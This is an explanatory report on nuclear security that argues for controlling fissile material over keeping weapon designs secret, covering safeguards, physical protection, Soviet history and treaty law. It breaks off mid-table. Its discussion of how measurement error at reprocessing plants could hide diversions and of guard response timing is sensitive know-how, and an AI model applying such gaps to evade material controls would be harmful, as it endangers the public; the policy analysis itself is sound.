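# Why nuclear security relies on controlling material rather than keeping weapon designs secret

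## What a nuclear weapon needs and what can be controlled

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from the nuclei of atoms, while a conventional bomb gets it from chemical reactions. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. It also requires a design and the ability to make the parts and assemble them into a working device. Governments have tried since 1945 to stop all three from spreading. Most of their measures, including treaties, inspections, export rules and guarded stores, deal with the material and the plants that produce it.

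Two fields of policy deal with controlling nuclear material. Non-proliferation policy aims to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuclear security, in the narrow official sense, means protecting nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage, though many writers use the phrase loosely for both fields. The same plutonium can concern either field, depending on who might take it.

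### Fission and the main types of weapon

In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Weapons mostly use two isotopes, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016) explains. (Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons.) A kilogram of either can release about 15 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, according to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

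A gun-type weapon uses conventional explosives to shoot one piece of uranium into another so that together they can sustain a chain reaction. An implosion weapon uses conventional explosives to compress a plutonium or uranium core until it is dense enough to sustain one. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be far more powerful than either. The United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki in August 1945, and tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952.

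### Who tries to control what

Material is the most elaborately controlled of the three requirements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, applies safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that aims to detect a state's diversion of nuclear material. Most countries have accepted safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. A full safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). The treaty exempts its five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) from this requirement. Each has volunteered some civil material or plants for inspection, and the agency chooses which of these to inspect.

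Guarding the material is a separate job, and national governments and the companies that run the plants are responsible for it. The guards, barriers and insider checks used to prevent theft are usually called physical protection.

Supplier countries add a third layer of control by restricting exports. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members that began meeting in 1971, keeps a "trigger list" of materials and equipment whose export requires safeguards in the receiving country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines the IAEA has circulated since 1978, has a similar list and a second one for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The IAEA belongs to neither group. Participating governments apply the groups' guidelines when they decide on exports. In this report, "material control" means safeguards, physical protection and these limits on production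 and trade.

The NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping others build weapons, but no international agency monitors design knowledge as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Each government protects its own secrets through classification. In the United States, the legal category is Restricted Data, which covers weapon design, the production of fissile material and its use for energy. This report uses "knowledge control" to mean classification, censorship and other limits on who may learn or publish technical information.

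The two kinds of control overlap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists include software and "related technology" as well as equipment, and Restricted Data includes methods of producing uranium and plutonium. Much of the knowledge that governments guard is therefore about how to make the material.

The ability to build a weapon is the hardest of the three to regulate, because it depends on people's expertise and on workshops. NTI lists chemistry, physics, metallurgy, electronics and explosives among the fields of expertise a weapon programme would need, along with advanced manufacturing. Security clearances restrict some of these people, and dual-use export rules restrict some of the machines. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes that gave Soviet weapon scientists other work, so that nobody else would hire them for their old skills. The National Academies'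 *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) names the Nuclear Cities Initiative and the "Lab to Lab" programme among them. Such programmes could make scientists less tempted to sell their knowledge, but could not remove it.

### How uranium becomes weapon material

Uranium is a fairly common metal that is mined in many countries. Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because about 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises the share of uranium-235.

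Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by a mass difference of little more than 1%. Nearly all plants now use gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin a gaseous uranium compound at high speed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the heavier molecules drift towards the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the centre. Each machine changes the proportions only slightly, so operators pass the gas through large numbers of them in turn. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the process as extremely costly, difficult and slow, and considers it one of the central barriers to making a bomb.

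The uses of uranium depend on how enriched it is. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to 5% uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), which the IAEA classes as "direct use" material, meaning it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched to more than 90%. The 20% line is a regulatory convention that some specialists dispute. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025* (Frieß, Kütt and colleagues), an appendix to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites studies that conclude some uranium below the line could also be used in a weapon. The question has become more pressing because several small reactor designs would use fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%.

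The same appendix lists the world's 23 significant enrichment plants, which are in 14 states. Eleven of those states had a plant in operation in 2025. Argentina's plant shows no sign of production, Japan's has produced nothing since 2019, and the condition of Iran's plants is uncertain after Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 and early 2026.

Enrichment plants vary widely in size. Engineers measure their capacity in separative work units, which reflect the effort needed to split uranium into a richer and a poorer portion. The commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands can perform about 5.1 million units a year, while Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta can perform between 30,000 and 45,000, less than a hundredth as much. A military programme therefore needs an industrial plant, but the plant can be much smaller than those serving the nuclear power industry, so its size may not reveal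 it.

### How reactors make plutonium

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and then decays into plutonium-239. Every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium, including reactors built only to generate electricity.

The plutonium in spent fuel is unusable in a weapon until an operator separates it from the leftover uranium and the intensely radioactive fission products, a step known as reprocessing. This is chemically simpler than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radiation makes it difficult. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the work requires heavily shielded facilities with remotely operated equipment. Spent fuel from the most common type of power reactor contains only about 1% plutonium, so a reprocessing plant handles a lot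 of dangerous material to obtain a small amount of plutonium.

Fewer states reprocess spent fuel than enrich uranium. Frieß and colleagues count eight that had significant reprocessing plants in operation in 2025: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Britain closed the last of its large plants in 2022. Japan began building one at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027. Rokkasho is a very large commercial project, so its delays are a poor guide to how long a small military plant would take, but they give some idea of the engineering involved.

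Plutonium also comes in grades. Weapon designers prefer material with more than 90% plutonium-239, while the plutonium in typical power-reactor fuel contains only 50–60%. Frieß and colleagues nevertheless describe reactor-grade plutonium as usable in weapons, so separated plutonium from civil programmes also needs protection.

### Significant quantities

Inspectors need to know how much missing material should alarm them. For this, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The current edition, published in 2022, gives 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 contained in HEU.

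The figure counts only the contained uranium-235, so a significant quantity of uranium has a total weight of 125 kilograms at 20% enrichment and about 28 kilograms at 90%. For uranium below 20%, the agency uses a higher figure of 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235 because that uranium would need further enrichment to become direct-use material.

These are planning figures, of no use to a weapon designer. They allow for losses in processing, and the glossary distinguishes them from critical masses, the minimum amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. A smaller loss is not necessarily harmless. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, objects that people often mistake the figure for the minimum needed for a bomb. He also notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

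The figure determines how often inspectors must visit a plant to ensure that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that if the agency adopted the American number for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its member states have been reluctant to pay for. The 8-kilogram figure therefore reflects a judgement about budgets and diplomacy as well as physics.

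### States and non-state groups

Frieß and colleagues observe that every state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some ability to produce fissile material for weapons, and several states are using that ability now. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that India is producing plutonium for weapons and that Pakistan is producing both plutonium and HEU. The panel believes that Israel produces plutonium and says that North Korea is able to make both materials. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six in the 1980s and dismantled them in the early 1990s. NTI judges that many other countries could develop nuclear weapons if they chose to, though acquiring the material would be their most significant hurdle.

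Material control can make production slower and more expensive for a determined government, and raise the chance that others notice in time to respond, but it cannot make production impossible. The IAEA offers "credible assurances" that states are keeping their commitments, says that absolute assurance is impossible, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter violations. Even detection may not stop a programme. Iran had enriched uranium to as much as 60% by early 2025, while the IAEA measured its growing stock.

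A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, is in a very different position. It has no reactor and no enrichment plant, and could hardly build either unnoticed. It would have to steal fissile material, buy it from someone who had stolen it, or receive it from a state. The National Academies found that obtaining enough material remains the most significant barrier to an improvised nuclear device, their term for a crude bomb of this kind, and that expertise is a lesser one. They also expected such a device to be unreliable and its yield hard to predict, which would be small comfort in a city where it worked. (A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive substances without any nuclear explosion, is much easier to make and needs no fissile material.)

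Different institutions deal with the two cases. IAEA inspectors check whether a government is keeping its promises, but they have no guards to protect stored material. Preventing theft depends on how well each state physically protects its own fissile material. The National Academies knew of no case in which terrorists had acquired a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device, but they did not regard the barrier as permanent. A corrupt insider could help a group get past the guards, or a government might decide to supply a group itself. A state could also lose control of its weapons, material or experts, and the study gives as examples an economic collapse in Pakistan and the fall of the Kim regime in North Korea. Both countries also produce fissile material or have the facilities to do so.

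## The argument for guarding material rather than designs

Scientists working on the first atomic bombs argued for control of uranium before any bomb had been used. In June 1945 a committee at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), addressed a paper to the US Secretary of War, now known as the Franck Report (1945) after the committee's chairman, the physicist James Franck. Most people remember it for opposing a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, but the committee also asked how the United States could protect itself once other countries knew that such bombs worked.

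The Franck Report of June 1945 began by rejecting secrecy as a way to protect the United States. Physicists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission. British scientists knew as much as the Americans about the basic wartime advances, and Soviet scientists had enough experience to retrace the American work within a few years. The report called it "foolish to hope" that secrecy could protect the country for longer than that. It said other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

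The committee was almost as doubtful about monopolizing uranium ore. Canada, Belgium and British India controlled the largest known deposits, but the old mines in Czechoslovakia were outside Western control. The Soviet Union also covered a fifth of the world's land, so it would have been rash to assume that it had no uranium.

The committee still proposed controlling uranium, but by international agreement. An international board could post agents at the mines and allot each nation too little ore for large-scale production of bomb material. This was simple, but it would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, nations could produce as much as they liked while the board kept exact records of every pound of uranium mined. This approach, much like the IAEA's accounting today, would require more trust.

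### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Nine months later the US government had a more detailed scheme. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on atomic energy that included General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

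The consultants' argument started with uranium, the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy out of clay or iron. But anyone who wanted a bomb had to begin with uranium, and rich ore seemed to occur only in special geological conditions.

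They then listed the activities they considered dangerous, which were those that solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: finding the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon itself. The list included mining and refining uranium, enrichment, running reactors that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on all of these. Nations and private companies could do the safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under licence.

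The consultants first tried to design a system in which nations kept their own mines and plants and inspectors watched them, but they unanimously gave it up. A single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would have needed 300 inspectors, by one estimate, and the inspectors would have had to work out what each government intended to do with a product that served peaceful and military purposes equally well. Intentions would matter much less under an international monopoly, because the existence of any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would itself be a warning sign.

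The plan also required the United States to give up its secrets in stages. Delegates to the United Nations would need some theoretical information before they could discuss the plan. The Authority would need most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial know-how when it began production, and information on bomb construction only at the end.

Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage of disclosure, which covered information for the UN negotiations, might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and uranium to arm itself within five years. The committee seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could move so fast, and it thought the disclosure would make no appreciable difference to a slower programme.

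The estimate covered theoretical information, mostly about peaceful uses, with almost no practical know-how, so it does not show how much a leaked bomb design would help a rival. The consultants were more cautious than the committee and did not believe that anyone could reliably estimate the value of American theoretical knowledge to a rival. They thought it might save a year or so, or no significant time. It would help a rival to avoid dead ends and work on several steps at once, but the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years.

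They were willing to share the information because explaining the theory to foreign delegates would not move any bombs, plants or uranium out of the United States. If the plan collapsed halfway, the American advantage would depend on those physical things and less and less on what other countries did not know.

Governments never put the plan into effect. The American delegate Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union would not accept it.

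### Groves's ore policy and the Smyth Report

Groves signed the letter that accompanied the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, but he had been pursuing a national version of uranium control since the war. He worked through the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain had set up. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he meant it to control the world market in uranium ore. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that Groves saw ore, even more than secrecy, as the key to an American monopoly (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*).

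For a time the policy seemed to have worked. In a letter of 3 December 1945 to the chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the Trust, Groves put the Trust countries' share of current uranium output at 97%. That figure covered only countries that were already producing, though Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives it as a share of all the world's known uranium. Of the low-grade deposits that a country might work regardless of cost in ten years or more, Groves estimated that the Trust countries had 35% and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. He told the chairman that complete control was impossible.

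Meanwhile the government was publishing much of the physics. In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, with a foreword by Groves. Smyth left out the design of the bomb but said a good deal about which lines of research had succeeded. For example, he reported that measurements at Columbia University in 1940 had made carbon look promising as a moderator, the substance that slows neutrons in a reactor. Results like this can keep another country from pursuing the wrong approach.

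In December 1945 a committee of senior project scientists sorted the remaining secrets into three classes. Barnard and colleagues report that it wanted to publish a large body of scientific fact at once and release some critical items of basic theory later. Even these scientists, who most wanted openness, would have withheld information on making weapons and running production plants until an effective system of international control existed.

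Groves still needed to keep the ore policy itself secret. His letter asked for the Trust's figures to be kept even from American citizens, some of whom might try to profit from them. When a co-author applied to publish the Franck Report in 1946, Manhattan Project censors removed its references to thorium. Wellerstein thinks they probably did so because Groves was secretly trying to gain control of the world's thorium supplies too.

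### Uranium and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet programme tested both policies because it had a great deal of information and very little uranium. Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 how much material a bomb would need, according to an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, though the German invasion prevented the paper from being published. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, also gave Soviet intelligence a fairly complete picture of how an implosion bomb was supposed to work.

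It is hard to establish how much time this saved. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid all the work themselves. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward, but that the country could have built one within a few years without it.

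The shortage of uranium is much better documented. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes decades of disappointing searches in Central Asia, where the ores were scattered, low-grade and expensive to extract. In the spring of 1945 the secret police could count only 430 tons of available ore, most of which would have been rock. That May, the Moscow laboratory at the centre of the project had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). Its first research reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor built to make plutonium would need 150.

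A Soviet search team made up the difference at the end of the war by bringing back about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds from Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly believed this saved a year. Mines in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany then eased the shortage. Before the war ended, Franck's committee had named the Czechoslovak deposits as a gap in any Western monopoly.

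Acheson's committee also thought a capable rival might gain a year at most from the American disclosures. Both figures are rough, and Kurchatov's comes second-hand from a colleague. Still, they do little to support the idea that a store of raw uranium is always worth far more than information.

Soviet physicists had begun working out the physics in the middle of the war, but the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and plants that would turn uranium into bomb material. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* puts the workforce in the late 1940s at hundreds of thousands, counting construction workers, many of whom were prisoners. Gordin concludes that the shortage of uranium, the state of heavy industry and competing civilian needs slowed the programme most.

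Groves had predicted these obstacles, but he badly overestimated how long they would last. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In a 1948 article that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes, he claimed that it could not have built a bomb within ten years even with the complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project, but it tested one the next year. In his 1945 letter, he had written that Soviet ore would probably stay out of reach unless the country completely disregarded the cost of producing it, which Stalin was more or less prepared to do. The ore policy delayed a Soviet bomb but did not prevent it, and much the same is true of secrecy.

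### Five tests for telling material from knowledge

Uranium and information both saved the Soviet Union time, but for a government, controlling uranium is very different from controlling information. Five questions show how.

| Test | Fissile material | Weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it without loss? | No. If a thief takes a kilogram, the owner is a kilogram short. | Yes. The owner still has the original and may notice nothing. |
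| Can others rediscover it independently? | No. They can produce more, but only with uranium and a suitable plant. | Yes, if they have competent scientists and enough time. |
| Can the owner recall it once it is out? | Sometimes, if someone finds it before it is used. | No. |
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, within the limits of measurement. | No. |
| Is production slow and visible? | Usually, though less so than in 1945. | No. A small group can work in an ordinary office. |

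Los Alamos illustrates the first test. Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein notes that they caught no spies there. Fuchs could pass on what he knew without removing any documents. If he had taken plutonium, the loss would eventually have shown up in an inventory.

Uranium ore does worse on these tests than fissile material because prospectors can undermine a monopoly by finding new deposits. Before the war, few people had a reason to look for uranium, so most thought it was rare. The search that followed showed it to be reasonably plentiful. Fissile material in a form fit for weapons is more reliably scarce because someone has to manufacture it.

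People cannot copy practical skill as they copy a drawing. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the United States had experience others could gain only by making atomic weapons, and that disclosing information would not create it elsewhere. This kind of skill, often called tacit knowledge, takes time to acquire, as material does, but an inspector cannot weigh it, and it can leave the country with the person who has it.

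Plans for an enrichment plant count as knowledge on all five tests, and a country that obtains them still has to build the plant. But they help it make the material that controls are supposed to keep scarce, which is why Restricted Data covers them too.

### The argument in premises

The case for concentrating on material has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material.
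2. Fissile material is hard to make unseen.
3. Governments and inspectors can count it and guard it.
4. Other people can copy weapon designs or work them out again.
5. Effort spent on protection therefore buys more when it goes into protecting material.

The first premise has held up well, although some of the reasoning of 1946 has not. Lilienthal's consultants thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a thermonuclear device six years later. Even that device needed fissile material for the fission explosion that set it off. A better objection is that design and skill are also necessary, so the need for material is not by itself a reason to put material first. "Why a design is not yet a weapon" examines how much a group with a design must still do to build a working device.

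The Soviet case counts against the second premise. In October 1946, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and the CIA's account shows that they barely changed this estimate before the Soviet test of August 1949. The Soviet Union had built an enormous industry without foreigners seeing enough of it to judge its progress. Lilienthal's consultants had warned that a vast effort might be concealed. They also remarked that the huge size and power consumption of the American enrichment plants were "not a law of nature", and gas centrifuges have since proved them right, as "What happened as nuclear knowledge spread" explains.

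Those consultants would have disputed the third premise too, at least for material in national hands. They thought inspection alone could not safeguard government-owned plants, because rivalry would push governments to evade it and inspectors would always lag behind the technology. Most of the world's civil plants now operate under roughly the arrangement they rejected. "How fissile material is counted and guarded, and where this fails" covers its record, including measurement errors and thefts.

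Defenders of secrecy can accept the fourth premise and say that it misses the point. As Wellerstein sets out the case that a well-informed general such as Groves would have made, secrecy was meant to make other countries spend more and wait longer for the bomb, not to deny it to them forever. They would have to reinvent many industrial tricks, and the expense might put some of them off altogether. This is a fair reply, since material control can offer little more than delay against a determined government. Its strength depends on how much work a design takes. "The Nth Country Experiment" describes an attempt to find out with inexperienced physicists and public sources, and "The Progressive case and the law that treats weapon ideas as secret from birth" shows what happened when the US government tried to suppress a magazine article.

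Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on what each approach costs. Keeping a drawing in a safe is cheap compared with guarding and inspecting a plant for decades, so a modest amount of secrecy could be worth the money even if it eventually fails. The cost estimates from the Nth Country Experiment have some bearing on this, and "What the evidence supports" returns to the balance between secrecy and material control.

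### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the conclusion depends on. Imagine a terrorist group with a 1% chance of getting enough fissile material. If it succeeds, it has a 50% chance of having a usable design, and if it has both, a 20% chance of building a weapon that works. These numbers are invented for illustration. Because each chance assumes success at the step before, the overall chance is the product of the three:

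0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

The group's overall chance of getting a weapon is 0.001. If somebody published a complete and correct design, the group's chance of having a working design would rise from 0.5 to 1 at most, which would double the overall chance to 0.002. If the group instead hired experts who could certainly build the weapon, the chance of building it successfully would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the overall chance would be 0.005. But if a guard let the group take enough material, the chance of obtaining the material would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the overall chance would be 0.1, which is a hundred times the original figure and fifty times the figure after publication.

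Improvements in protection work differently from failures, so this argument for guarding material is not decisive. Halving any one of the three chances halves their product. The product falls to 0.0005 whether the chance of getting material is halved to 0.005, the chance of having a design is halved to 0.25, or the chance of successful construction is halved. If secrecy could halve the chance of having a design for a tenth of what it would cost to halve the chance of getting material, a government with a small budget should begin with secrecy.

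The case for guarding material therefore rests on which factor a government can keep low. The material factor starts at 0.01 in the example because guards protect the material, and they can keep it there for years if they do their job. They can also correct some mistakes by tightening a store's security or recovering stolen material. But each publication, leak or independent discovery of a secret design raises the second factor, and no government can lower it again by making people forget. Halving that factor through secrecy may last for years, but the reduction is temporary.

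The example also leaves out the number of groups that try. An easily available design might tempt people who would otherwise never have considered building a weapon. If publication increased the number of groups trying from one to ten and doubled each group's chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.02, instead of doubling as in the simple version. That is still only a fifth of the 0.1 expected if a single group obtained the material.

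For a government that has its own enrichment plant, the chance of obtaining material might instead be 0.9. If the other two factors stay the same, its overall chance is 0.09. Extra material could raise this by only a ninth, while a published design could double it and expert help with construction could multiply it by five. Such a state may therefore gain more from getting a design or experienced engineers from abroad than from getting material. To be effective, material control would mostly have had to happen earlier, while the state was still trying to get the plant.

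## How fissile material is counted and guarded, and where this fails

Safeguards are mainly a check on governments, and physical protection mainly guards against thieves, but the two overlap because plant operators who keep good records of their material are also more likely to notice a theft.

### Balancing the books

A state with a full safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and sends the agency the design of every plant that will hold any. Inspectors use the design to work out where to measure the material and where it could leave the building. They then visit the plant to check that it matches the design.

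The agency divides each plant into areas with separate accounts. The operator measures whatever enters or leaves an area and periodically inventories what is inside. The state reports these figures to the agency.

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything, so they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count containers and measure a selection of them. They can then seal a container or leave a camera running in a store. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can be fairly confident that nobody has opened the container and need not measure its contents again. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this unbroken record of measurements, seals and recordings "continuity of knowledge". Its guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

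At the end of each accounting period comes a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The 2007 plutonium account for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was running tests that year, is a simple example. CNIC (the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power) has published the account. The plant began the year with 737 kilograms of plutonium, separated another 1,880, shipped none out and ended it with 2,612. The closing stock is about 5 kilograms less than the opening stock plus the newly separated plutonium, or 6 in the published account, which uses rounded numbers. The account divides this gap among waste, nuclear loss (mainly radioactive decay) and a remainder that is unaccounted for.

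A state's nuclear material account can balance even if the state has left a whole plant off its declaration. The IAEA therefore asks states to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The agency also wants the design of a new plant as soon as a government decides to build it. An older rule let states wait until about 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran.

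### The measurement problem

A reprocessing plant's plutonium records never balance exactly. The plant dissolves spent fuel, and much of the plutonium moves through tanks and pipes in liquid. Some sticks to the equipment, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement has a small error. According to CNIC's *Data*, a note on Japan's plutonium in 2004, output can appear smaller than input in one year and larger in another.

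How much this matters depends on the size of the plant. Rokkasho's designers intended it to separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. Suppose that the operator can measure a year's throughput to within 1%, a round figure chosen for illustration:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

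The accounts alone could not rule out the loss of ten significant quantities. Japan's older plant at Tokai separated only 259 kilograms in 2004, so the same 1% measurement error there would be 2.6 kilograms, about a third of a significant quantity.

To bring the uncertainty at Rokkasho down to one significant quantity, the operator would have to measure to within 0.1%. Reliable detection would take still more precision, because inspectors have to ignore differences that ordinary error could produce to avoid constant false alarms. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kilograms if the standard error is 80 kilograms.

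Balancing the accounts more often helps. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kilograms, and 1% of that is 6.7 kilograms, which is less than a significant quantity. But the benefit over a year depends on the kind of error. If the monthly errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the yearly uncertainty is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kilograms. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong by the same 1% every month, the errors add up to 80 kilograms again.

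Small errors did build up at Tokai. In January 2003 a Japanese official said that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than originally estimated. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported this as enough for 25 bombs. The official attributed the gap mostly to poor measurement and miscalculation. He may well have been right, since the original estimate was itself uncertain, but a gap of 25 significant quantities after a quarter of a century is still awkward for a safeguards system.

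The standard reply is that nobody relies on accounts alone. CNIC reports that the Japanese government makes this argument, saying that surveillance and seals supplement the material balance. Safeguards at Rokkasho also include an on-site laboratory and equipment that monitors the solutions in the tanks. Anyone who wanted to remove 80 kilograms would have to get it past all of these measures and the guards.

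Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002) made one of the more alarming claims about the plant, warning that someone could steal or divert enough plutonium for several bombs each year. The arithmetic shows only that the accounts might miss such a loss, and a thief would have to get past much more than the accounts.

Surveillance is a weaker safeguard when the suspect is the government itself. A camera can show that a container left a room but not how much plutonium was in it, and a government can order the inspectors out. Japan has never challenged safeguards in this way, and the Carnegie Endowment calls its compliance exemplary.

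### Guards, barriers and insiders

Accounting can take weeks or months to reveal a loss, so a plant also needs physical protection that can stop a thief within minutes. The plant keeps the material in a strong room inside a guarded building on a fenced site, with alarms at each layer. The regulator usually tells the operator what sort of attackers to prepare for, including how many, how well armed, and whether they have help from inside.

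Barriers delay intruders to give the guards time to arrive. If intruders need 15 minutes to get from the fence to the material and out again, and an armed force arrives 10 minutes after an alarm, an alarm at the fence gives the guards 5 minutes to spare. If the first alarm goes off at the strong-room door, when the intruders need only 6 more minutes, the guards arrive too late. A stronger door is of little use unless someone is watching it and guards are close enough to respond to an alarm.

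An employee with a pass is already past most of these layers. Plants therefore vet their staff, require at least two people present when anyone handles the material, put radiation detectors at the exits, and have different people keep the records and move the containers. Accounting also helps, because an insider who is not caught at the gate may still leave a discrepancy in the records.

Counting and guarding sometimes fail. In 1992 an employee of the Luch institute at Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of HEU over several months, roughly a twentieth of a significant quantity. The institute had not noticed the loss, and the police caught him by chance. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee to protest. They took nothing, but they reached the outside wall of the building where the United States stores much of its HEU.

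We can't tell from these two cases how often thefts succeed, because the record includes only thefts that somebody noticed, and the one at Luch almost went undetected.

### What the law requires

The main treaty on guarding material is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original 1980 version dealt mostly with international transport. Its parties amended it in 2005, and the amendment took effect in 2016. States that have joined the amended convention must protect civil nuclear material in use, storage and transport within their own borders, protect civil nuclear plants against sabotage, and treat theft and smuggling of the material as crimes.

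The convention sorts material into categories by type and amount, so that the most dangerous gets the most protection. The top category starts at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity. Beyond that, the convention is fairly general. States must apply principles such as defence in layers as far as is reasonable and practicable, but each government sets its own standards. The convention exempts all military material.

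Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every member of the United Nations, including those that have not joined the convention, and does not exempt military material. It requires every state to have "appropriate effective" measures to account for nuclear material, secure it and physically protect it. The Council did not define "appropriate effective", so two governments with very different standards can both claim to comply.

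Most of the practical detail on guarding nuclear material is in IAEA recommendations, which cover matters such as access control, guard forces and insider threats. A state may ignore them unless it has accepted them in some other way. Many governments have written them into national rules, and some supplier countries insist on them before they will export nuclear material. The agency also organises reviews by foreign specialists, but only if the host government asks for one. No international inspector has the right to visit a store and test its guards, although safeguards inspectors can check its accounts.

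Governments have a legitimate reason to resist that kind of inspection, because guard rosters and building plans would help an attacker. Physical protection therefore also depends on some secrecy. This secrecy is easier to restore than secrecy about weapon physics, since a site can change its locks and routines after a leak.

### Who checks the world's stocks

Civil safeguards cover a small part of the world's fissile material. The table shows the International Panel on Fissile Materials' estimates for the start of 2025, in tonnes, and shares calculated from those estimates.

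| | HEU (unirradiated) | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
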